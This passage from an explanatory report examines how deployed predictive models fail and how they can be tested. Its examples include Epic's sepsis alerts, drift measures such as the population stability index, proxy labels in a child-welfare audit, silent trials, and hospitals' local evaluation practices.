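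Epic replied that a higher threshold, which gives fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). But raising the threshold can only increase the number of missed cases. In a five-hospital study summarised by TechTarget, version 1 of the model at thresholds of 8 to 10 gave fewer false alarms than simpler scores, but it missed more cases and gave later warnings than two of them. Singh said the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it starts, and he did not accuse Epic of getting its own analysis wrong.

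A second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), examined the timing by testing the same model three times on 77,582 hospital stays, each time with fewer of its scores. The study treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis) as a sign that a clinician had recognised the problem. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal definition.

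| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the first row is better than Epic's advertised range, so a move to a new hospital with different patients is unlikely to explain most of the gap between Epic's figures and 0.63. The choice of which scores to include probably matters more.

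Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspects that some of the Epic model's inputs encode, "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The evidence is good but indirect. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits but no orders. When they kept only the scores from before treatment, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the Epic model's fall may therefore have happened because early prediction is difficult and little information is available before treatment. The extra fall is consistent with the model relying on doctors' orders, but rerunning it without the antibiotic inputs would have been a more direct test.

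The university's announcement also makes these results easy to misunderstand. It says the model could correctly identify a high-risk patient 87% of the time, but that figure is the AUROC, and only 16% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Epic pointed to other organisations that had used the same model with different workflows and reported benefits for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, discuss one such study, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after alerts were introduced. They consider the study prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes, and because staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases. Another study, cited by Kamran and colleagues,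 found that patients did not get antibiotics sooner. Still, an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion could help if it prompts a busy team to act, and a test of predictive accuracy would not detect that benefit.

### Why results varied between hospitals

The model performed worse in at least one other hospital than it did in Michigan. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023), the research letter that Malcom describes, compared the model's performance at nine hospitals using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the AUROC for each hospital, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

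The AUROC was lowest, at 0.54 and 0.56, in the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of encounters. It was highest, at 0.72, in the two where sepsis was rarest, at 4.0% and 4.8%. The hospitals in between fit the pattern less well. One with a sepsis rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70, while another with a rate of 6.5% had 0.60.

Prevalence alone does not change the AUROC, so the cause must be something that tends to accompany a high rate of sepsis. One plausible cause is the larger share of patients with cancer or several illnesses, who can appear to have sepsis when they do not. But nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of factors that tend to occur together.

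### Version 2 and the problem of a copied threshold

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021 and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company also switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, as the eCARTv5 deterioration score does, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Patel and colleagues say Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for retraining.

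The new label, known as Sepsis-3, no longer depends on billing codes, but it still relies on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected is therefore labelled as not having it, and if the model flags that patient, the alert counts as a false alarm.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained it. For each system they found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

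| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. In a version of the timing test, Wong and colleagues ended each sepsis patient's record at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and version 2's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

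One weakness is that staff could see the alerts. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and these orders make the patient more likely to be recorded as having sepsis. The rate of sepsis did not rise when the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that the effect was small, but all four were already using version 1's alerts.

The second row of the table shows why hospitals cannot safely copy each other's thresholds. Suppose five patients with sepsis at one hospital have scores of 9, 12, 14, 20 and 40, and five at another have scores of 20, 30, 37, 50 and 70. A threshold of 14 catches three of the five at the first hospital, and a threshold of 37 catches three at the second. If the hospitals swapped thresholds, their AUROCs would not change, but the first would catch only one of its five patients, and the second would catch all five with many more false alarms.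 Staff at the first hospital would get fewer alerts and might take that for an improvement.

A vendor's suggested threshold can also perform differently from one hospital system to another. Epic recommended 25 for initial evaluations of version 2. On the figures above, that threshold would catch fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems. Keeping the old version's threshold after an upgrade would be worse. At Mass General Brigham, the Massachusetts hospital group that Dutta and colleagues studied, 21% of all encounters reached a score of 9 on version 2, so an old threshold of 6 would have flagged even more.

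The last row of the table qualifies the sensitivity. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching 42% of the total.

### How the definition of sepsis changes the result

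Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters without showing the scores to clinicians, so the alerts could not influence treatment. They had trained the model on the group's own records. They then compared one set of scores with three standard definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |
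| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |

The PPVs are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these AUROCs. The definition with the highest AUROC does not have the highest PPV, partly because so few patients meet it.

The model was trained on the Sepsis-3 definition but ranked patients most accurately under SEP-1. One likely reason is that SEP-1 relies heavily on signs of inflammation and organ damage, which the model receives as inputs. The Adult Sepsis Event requires several days of antibiotics, so, like the rule in the Berlin test, it also depends on a doctor's later decisions. The typical patient also met the Adult Sepsis Event definition 1.7 hours after arrival but SEP-1 only after 5.8 hours, which left more time for the model to receive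 data before SEP-1 onset.

These results make it risky to compare figures from different studies. Part of the difference between version 1's 0.63 in Michigan and version 2's 0.89 in Massachusetts comes from the studies' different definitions. The comparison by Wong and colleagues is better evidence of improvement because it tested both versions on the same patients, using one definition.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall significantly when they used only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. This holds for scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics. But with scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although a summary measure based on PPV improved. Wong and colleagues found almost no fall in the same comparison, so the evidence that version 2 works independently of doctors is encouraging but mixed.

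None of the definitions necessarily marks the time when a doctor should act. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases. On average they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. At Emory and MetroHealth, version 2's correct alerts typically came 1.9 and 4.2 hours before that point. An alert can therefore come before the patient meets the model's definition of sepsis but after clinicians would have started treatment. The survey used only eight written cases, though, and sepsis may be easier to recognise on paper than on a ward.

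### Counting patients or counting alerts

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared results counted by patient with results counted by prediction, using the same definition for both. They tested version 2, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts.

They first gave each hospitalisation a single score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, and at a threshold of 25 there were six false alerts for every true one.

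Then, for each hour, they took a patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

A patient's score might cross the threshold on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and again on Thursday a few hours before sepsis begins. The first method counts one success and discards the earlier alerts. The second counts the alerts from Monday to Wednesday as false alarms, as the nurse who answered them would have.

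The gap may be a different size elsewhere. Dutta and colleagues also checked predictions against the next eight hours, but used a locally trained model, and found an AUROC of 0.84. The model at Tufts had not been retrained, and the hourly method there was probably stricter. It compared patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time, so the model's score did not benefit from sepsis being most common soon after arrival.

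The right unit depends on what the hospital does with the score. If staff use it to put patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay, one result per hospitalisation is reasonable. If each alert interrupts a nurse, the hospital needs to count alerts.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce interruptions, but this can make the alarm less useful even when the model is unchanged. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come just before sepsis began.

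### Epic's reply to the meta-analysis

Patel and colleagues combined three studies of the sepsis model and calculated an average AUROC of 0.65, well below Epic's advertised range. The average is less reliable than a total of 922,754 patients would imply, because the two Michigan studies cover overlapping periods at the same hospital and probably count many patients twice. Results also differ so much between hospitals that the average doesn't reliably predict the model's performance at any one of them.

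In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that the studies had largely tested first-generation models. The spokesperson said that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital and that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems. Epic also said it already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally.

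Epic is right that all three sepsis studies tested version 1. However, according to figures that Epic gave to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations still used that version in August 2025, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used version 2. The studies' results were still relevant to patients in the organisations using version 1. Hospitals that upgrade still need to test the model locally, because most alerts in the validation that Epic cites were false even after local retraining.

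### What a nurse could infer from the alert

A nurse who answered version 1's alerts in Michigan could have learned that most were false. With a PPV of 12%, only two or three of every 20 flagged patients would have sepsis. The nurse might also have noticed alerts for patients who were already receiving antibiotics. That observation needs no statistics and comes close to the main finding of Kamran and colleagues. But such an alert could also mean that the patient was getting worse. To tell the difference, the nurse would have needed to know that antibiotic orders could raise the score. Otherwise, a nurse could easily mistake the alert for independent confirmation of the doctor's judgment, even though the score was partly based on that judgment.

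The absence of an alert did little to rule out sepsis. In the 2021 test, sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all stays and in 5.4% of those without an alert. Nurses could not have worked this out from the alerts. With version 2, the lack of an alert in the first hour may mean only that the blood count has not come back.

Experience with the product in one hospital can also mislead a nurse in another. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. A nurse who moved between them would see the same product name and the same 0-to-100 scale, and could not tell from the score alone that the thresholds differed.

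## Tests that reveal these failures, and what it takes to run them

The nurse who answers sepsis alarms lacks the records needed to judge the score. Different failures take different records to detect. The model's inputs are enough to detect a change in the patients. Comparing error rates between groups also requires true outcomes and each person's group. Detecting a bad proxy requires a measure of the real goal, which often nobody has collected.

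### Measuring a change in the inputs

Banks regularly test their credit-scoring models for distribution shift because they wait a long time to learn whether the scores were right. If a model gives 100 new customers an average default risk of 5%, the bank may need 12 months to see whether about five of them default. In the meantime, banks compare current customers with those in the training data, as Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) describe in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*.

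The most common measure is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides an input into bands and works out p, the share of training cases in each band, and q, the share of recent cases. The index is

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_j (q_j-p_j)\,\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

Suppose the mix of borrowers with high, middle and low incomes moves from 50/30/20 to 30/30/40:

| Income | Training share, p | Recent share, q | (q − p) ln(q/p) |
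|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Low | 20% | 40% | 0.14 |
| PSI | | | 0.24 |

Du Pisanie and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. This shift falls just short of the upper threshold. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical data, counts anything above 0.2 as significant, so a hospital could flag a shift that a bank would let pass.

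These rules also don't adjust for the number of cases. If an office scores 100 people a month and divides them into ten equal bands, chance alone produces an index of about 0.09 on average, and pushes it above 0.1 in roughly one month in three. Formal significance tests do take the number of cases into account, but with many cases they detect even trivial changes. With 100,000 customers, a change from 50% to 50.5% in the share who are men is statistically significant, though it hardly matters. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest adding up the smaller of the two shares in each band, which gives a measure that is easier to explain. For the borrowers above, 30% + 30% + 20% gives an overlap of 80%.

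None of these measures uses outcomes, so none can show whether the model has become less accurate. Suppose 2% of high-income borrowers default, 5% of middle-income borrowers and 10% of low-income borrowers, and the model has learned these rates correctly. After the shift in the table, its prediction for each borrower is still right, even though the index is 0.24. Now suppose instead that the mix of incomes does not change, but a rise in interest rates doubles every default rate. The index is zero, although the model predicts that 4.5% of borrowers will default and 9% do.

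*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies of monitoring, concludes that many shifts are harmless and that some failures produce no detectable shift. It also describes engineers who make up their own rules, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, and record them only in chat messages or personal notes. An operator in another department is unlikely to find out that such a rule exists.

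The index also doesn't show why an input changed. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender enters the market and runs a credit check on everybody. Every customer then has an extra recent enquiry on file and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

### Estimating errors before the outcomes arrive

Some methods try to detect whether a shift has made a model worse without waiting for outcomes. D3M, from Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. These models tend to agree on cases that resemble the data and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. The method has three steps:

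1. The developer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each case. Sampling from that range gives many slightly different versions of the model.
2. The developer takes a batch of unused cases from the original population, counts how often each version disagrees with the main model, and records the highest rate. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
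3. Once the model is in use, the monitoring software does the same calculation on a batch of new cases. It raises an alert if the highest rate exceeds, for example, 90% of the normal ones.

Suppose that in 90% of the original batches, no version disagreed with the main model on more than six of 50 cases. If one version then disagrees on nine of 50 new patients, D3M raises an alert before their outcomes are known. With this setting, about one batch in ten sets off an alert even when nothing has changed.

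Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on shifts known to make models worse. With batches of 50 cases, it detected the shift 99% of the time in microscope images of lymph nodes, 74% in everyday photographs and 69% in heart-disease records. With batches of ten, the rates were 89%, 40% and 38%. The heart-disease results varied widely between runs, so a small clinic could not rely on them. D3M raised few unnecessary alerts on hospital records where the model's performance had barely changed over several years.

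D3M's guarantees assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so they do not cover concept shift. The developer also has to build the model in a particular way, so a hospital cannot simply add D3M to a product it has bought. The method does not directly fit the tree-based models used in eCARTv5 and version 2 of Epic's sepsis alarm.

An alert from D3M also leaves open whether the patients have changed or a program has broken. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how much this matters, using a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. They tried to estimate the model's current F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV into one number between 0 and 1. The table gives the average error of each estimate:

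| What had really changed | Assuming nothing changed | Assuming the subscribers changed | Assuming the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The records, because a program lost activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Assuming the wrong cause gave a worse estimate than assuming that nothing had changed.

Their own method recreates current conditions in the records of past subscribers whose outcomes are known. If the age field has gone missing for 60% of current subscribers, an engineer deletes the same share of ages from the old records and fills the gaps as the live system does. The engineer then gives more weight to the kinds of old subscriber that have become more common, using only fields unaffected by the fault to identify them. Running the model on the altered records estimates its present accuracy, and running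 it again with the ages restored shows how much a repair would help.

When fields were missing from the streaming data, estimates of the model's accuracy that assumed no change were off by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Reweighting alone reduced the error to 4.9 points, and the full method to 3.0. The full method also gave the best estimates in most other comparisons, though for loan defaults it was sometimes less accurate than assuming no change.

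Leest and colleagues also simulated 12 weeks of monitoring with several faults at once. In week 6, a failed link to the subscribers' profiles affected many records, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting the payment codes would have helped most. A team could use this comparison to choose what to repair first. In week 8, the model became much worse as the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled, but the method did not detect this.

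The researchers created the faults themselves, so how well the method would work on real ones is unknown. In the main tests, they also assumed that engineers had identified every fault. The method requires logs of what each program did to the data, and it assumes that subscribers who look alike on the unaffected fields still behave as they did before.

No method can fully overcome concept shift using inputs alone. The deployer also needs at least some recent outcomes, for example from experts who review a random sample of cases.

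### Counting errors in each group

A test for unequal errors compares the model's answers with true outcomes, separately for each group. To estimate an error rate p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, an analyst needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

cases with known outcomes. For an error rate of 25% and a margin of five percentage points, n is about 288. If the group makes up 10% of all cases, the analyst needs a random sample of about 2,900, or has to pick extra cases from that group.

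Comparing error rates between two groups takes more cases. With 288 in each group, the difference is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Measuring how many true cases the model misses takes even more, because only true cases count. If 5% of patients deteriorate, finding 288 deteriorations in one group means following about 5,800 of its patients. If that group is a tenth of all patients, the hospital would need about 58,000 patients in total. A large hospital might reach that number in a few years, but the model or the patients may have changed by then.

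Testing a system on broad groups takes fewer cases but can miss a problem within a narrower group. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is deteriorating. Eticas, the organisation behind the paper, carried out the audit. Robot Laura overestimated the risk of death by about 14 percentage points for both men and women, so a comparison by sex alone would have shown little difference. But among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the alerts for men were correct, compared with 39.3% of those for women. The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the auditors had 2,874 records, of which far fewer were for young women with an alert.

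Which error rates to compare depends on the fairness measure, and no such measure can reveal prejudice in the records themselves.

### When the recorded outcome is the problem

A test against the recorded label cannot expose a bad proxy, as the care-management algorithm showed. Accuracy, AUROC and calibration all compare the model's outputs with that label, so more data or better statistics cannot reveal the problem.

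In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that covered 3.9 million children in a Latin American country. Officials presented the score as a child's risk of harm, but the audit found that the model predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families. The developers had considered five labels and chosen the one the model could predict best.

The model's AUROC was 0.94. Prevalence alone does not change AUROC, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard are not quite right to say that the rarity of separations, about three in every 1,000 children, inflated this figure. Their stronger point is that AUROC does not describe the threshold in use, which flagged the top 5% of children. At that threshold, the model caught 73% of the children who were separated. On those figures, only about 4% of the flagged children would be separated.

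Even a perfect AUROC would not have shown how many mistreated children the model missed, because many never enter a separation programme. There may be no place for them, a judge may decide against it, or the agency may never hear of them. The model directs caseworkers towards children who resemble past cases.

Testing such a model requires a measure of harm that does not depend on the agency's past decisions. Trained assessors could visit a random sample of families, including some that the model ranked low, since a model trained on a bad label would miss harmed children in that group. Such visits are expensive, and families whom nobody suspects may reasonably object. The researchers in the care-management study had an easier task because the patients' blood tests were already on file.

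### Running the model unseen

Running a model on live cases before anybody acts on its answers reveals many faults. In a silent trial, the model scores current patients in the setting where staff will use it, but the staff treating them do not see the scores. Researchers later compare the scores with what happened to the patients.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model being tested used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, a research team ran it on new patients while doctors treated them as usual. On these 523 kidneys, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney.

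The team had three possible explanations. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Most of the trouble came from the file format, which was JPEG for the original images and PNG for the new ones. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, its AUROC rose to 0.84 without any information about age or side.

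An analyst who looked only for changes in the patients would have found a real one and blamed it. The team did not treat the AUROC of 0.84 as the final result, because it had used those patients to find the fault. It retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where the AUROC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the version.

The check for bias was weaker. Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup they could assess, and 100% for girls, with no margin of error. But the second trial included only six blocked kidneys in girls. A model that catches 70% of such cases on average would catch all six about 12% of the time.

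*DEPLOYR*, a framework for running models inside a hospital's records system, lists other faults that silent trials expose. Live data may fail to reach the model. Researchers may have chosen their original patients using facts not yet known at the time of prediction. For example, a study might leave out everyone who went home within a day, but a live model has to score those patients too. A silent trial also keeps alerts from influencing the outcomes, as in the Massachusetts test of Epic's second sepsis model.

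A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the scores or whether patients will benefit. To find that out, *AI as an intervention* recommends experiments such as randomised trials, with silent trials as preparation. A silent trial that uses the wrong label will also repeat the original mistake, and a good result is weak evidence of how the model will perform two years later.

Hospitals that want to run a silent trial have little guidance. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI, cites work by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found inconsistent terms and no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare. An international project called CANAIRI is developing guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory when hospitals adopt AI, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in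 medicine*.

### Checks an operator can make without statistics

Operators can do some useful checks with a notebook and access to their own cases. The simplest is to count alerts each week. The Toronto model flagged every kidney, which anyone counting its alerts would have noticed within days. Smaller changes are harder to judge, because a ward that averages 40 alerts a week will often have as few as 30 or as many as 50 by chance. Staff need a few months of past counts for comparison.

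Another check is to choose some cases at random each month and look up what happened. Random selection matters because people remember the dramatic cases. Checking 20 random alerts gives a rough estimate of how many alerts are right, and the estimate improves as the monthly samples accumulate. A random sample of 20 patients without alerts is less informative. In the invented hospital at the start, where 20 of 875 unflagged patients deteriorated, such a sample would contain no missed cases 63% of the time.

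Working backwards is more efficient. Staff can count missed cases directly by listing every patient who deteriorated last month and checking whether the score had flagged each one beforehand and whether treatment had already begun.

Operators can also ask the developer or their own managers some questions:

- Whose records did the developer train the model on, from which years, and whom did it leave out?
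- What recorded event does the score predict?
- Who chose the threshold, and what share of true cases does it catch here?
- Has anything changed in how we collect the data, whom we see or how we treat them?

The last question comes from a longer list by Kwong and colleagues. The first two would have uncovered much of what the auditors found in the child-welfare system. The developers had left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training data, along with children whose parents they had no information about, but the model scored these children anyway. The stability index would also have revealed the missing age group, because it is infinite when a band has current cases but no training cases. The second question would have revealed that the score predicted separation. However, some developers treat this information as a trade secret and may not answer.

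| Check | Failures it can reveal | Failures it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per week | Broken data feeds, a changed threshold, large changes in the mix of cases | Wrong answers given at the usual rate |
| Outcomes of random cases | A large fall in the share of alerts that are right | Slow declines, and errors whose outcomes take years to appear |
| Working back from known outcomes | Many missed cases, alerts that come too late | Cases that nobody ever diagnosed or recorded |
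| Questions about training, label and threshold | An unsuitable label, people missing from the training data | Shortcuts, and faults the developer does not know about |

All four checks will usually fail to detect unequal errors. A ward that reviews 40 cases a month would need years to collect 288 cases from a minority group, and no single operator sees enough. Operators who reject people, such as recruiters, cannot look up what those people would have done. Someone with access to the whole organisation's records has to run the larger tests.

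### Who runs these tests

The best figures come from a survey of US hospitals in 2024, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed for the US government. It asked hospitals with predictive AI how many of their models they had tested on data from their own hospital or health system:

| | Most or all models | Some or few models | Don't know |
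|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Very few hospitals said they tested none of their models. Most of those that did not report testing answered "don't know", even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person does not know whether anyone has checked a model for bias, a nurse on the ward is unlikely to know.

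Testing had become more common since 2023, when 63% of hospitals checked most or all models for accuracy and 44% for bias. But while the share checking accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals that belonged to a larger system, it went from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. In 2024, 62% of system hospitals and 31% of independent hospitals checked for bias. Independent hospitals were also much less likely to use predictive AI (37% against 86%), so the gap affects fewer patients than it might seem to.

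Money and expertise explain some of the difference. A separate analysis of the 2023 survey found that local testing was more common in hospitals with high operating margins and in those that had developed their own models, according to Healthcare Dive. Its lead author, Paige Nong, said hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. These hospitals therefore often have the greatest need for local testing but are the least able to do it.

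These surveys probably overstate how much useful testing hospitals do. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and those that did were describing their own work. "Evaluated" could mean a thorough study or a quick look at one number. A hospital could also count a test that its parent system ran elsewhere, though the Ohio test of Sepsis Watch showed how much results can differ within one system.

Evidence that medical AI benefits patients is rarer still. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports a study of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. Researchers could link only 2.5% of them to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

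Outsiders have tested very few deployed systems in much of the world. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than 20 published in ten years, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. They found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

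The paper argues that the main obstacle is money, because auditors will acquire the skills once somebody pays for the work. No law or funding condition required any of Eticas's evaluations in these regions; each took place because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to pay for it. The paper says that small teams did the work on modest budgets, but does not give the costs. It calls for funders to make independent evaluation a condition of paying for an AI system.

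Access is another obstacle. An auditor must at least be able to put inputs into a system and observe the outputs, as Diakopoulos (2026) explains in *Auditing AI Behavior*. When Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, it could not get access and published its methods instead.

Even a finished audit may never reach the people who use the system. Eticas delivered its report on the child-welfare model in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the report never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone acted on the findings, and they assume the model is still scoring children.

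Their count leaves out tests that governments or companies ran and kept private, though such tests are of little use to a caseworker who never learns the results. Eticas also sells audits, so it has an interest in concluding that funders should pay for more of them.

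## What people without technical training notice

Operators who never see an audit have to judge a model from the cases they handle, one at a time and usually without knowing the correct answer. Researchers have studied what people notice in this position by building AI systems with deliberate faults and asking members of the public, recruiters and doctors to use them.

### Why ordinary use teaches little

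Even people who see every outcome can draw the wrong conclusion, because their own decisions affect what they see.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 223 physicians to treat invented patients with an invented disease. Each physician saw 60 patients, and an AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The labels therefore did not predict how well the drug worked, and the physicians had the evidence to work this out.

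The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 14 of the other 30 would recover. A physician who remembered only that more of the first group got better would conclude that the AI was right, although the difference came from the physician's own prescriptions. To discover that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

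In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated it at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct answer was zero. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among internet users.

Vinas and colleagues accept that a doctor who knows nothing else about a disease may be sensible to follow the label, and the participants probably assumed that somebody had validated the system. This is a good defence of their prescriptions but a weaker one of their ratings, which were supposed to reflect how the patients had done.

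Other faults appear only across many cases. Bommasani, one of the researchers who found bias in pymetrics' hiring tools, told Stanford University (2026), "We definitely didn't expect this." A single recruiter sees far fewer cases. Suppose a tool favours white candidates on 75% of shortlists on average. Over four shortlists, it has a 74% chance of favouring them at least three times, but a fair tool has a 31% chance, so a recruiter who noticed the pattern could reasonably put it down to luck.

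### Missing a fault and deferring to it

Someone who acts on a system's wrong answer may have missed the fault, or may have suspected it and followed the system anyway. A nurse who did not know what raised Epic's sepsis score could easily miss its fault. The Idaho appeal staff deferred to a formula they felt unable to question.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation. In an omission error, a person misses something because the system did not flag it, for example when ward staff relax because no sepsis alarm has sounded.

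It would be unfair to blame automation bias when an operator accepts a faulty output that they had no means of checking. Operators who miss a fault need better information, while those who defer to the system may need more time, more confidence or permission to disagree. Most experiments record only the final decision, which looks the same in both cases.

### A pattern in the training images

In a set of experiments reported in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) asked 769 people directly whether they thought a prototype that reads emotions from faces was biased. Participants saw examples of the images used to train it. In the starkest version, every happy face was white and every unhappy face was Black, so a model could learn to use race as a sign of emotion. In another version, all the faces were white.

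Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments in which researchers asked people whether an AI system that reads facial expressions treated every racial group equally. Most people noticed no bias in the training images. They became suspicious when they saw the system make mistakes, such as misreading Black people's expressions while reading white people's correctly.

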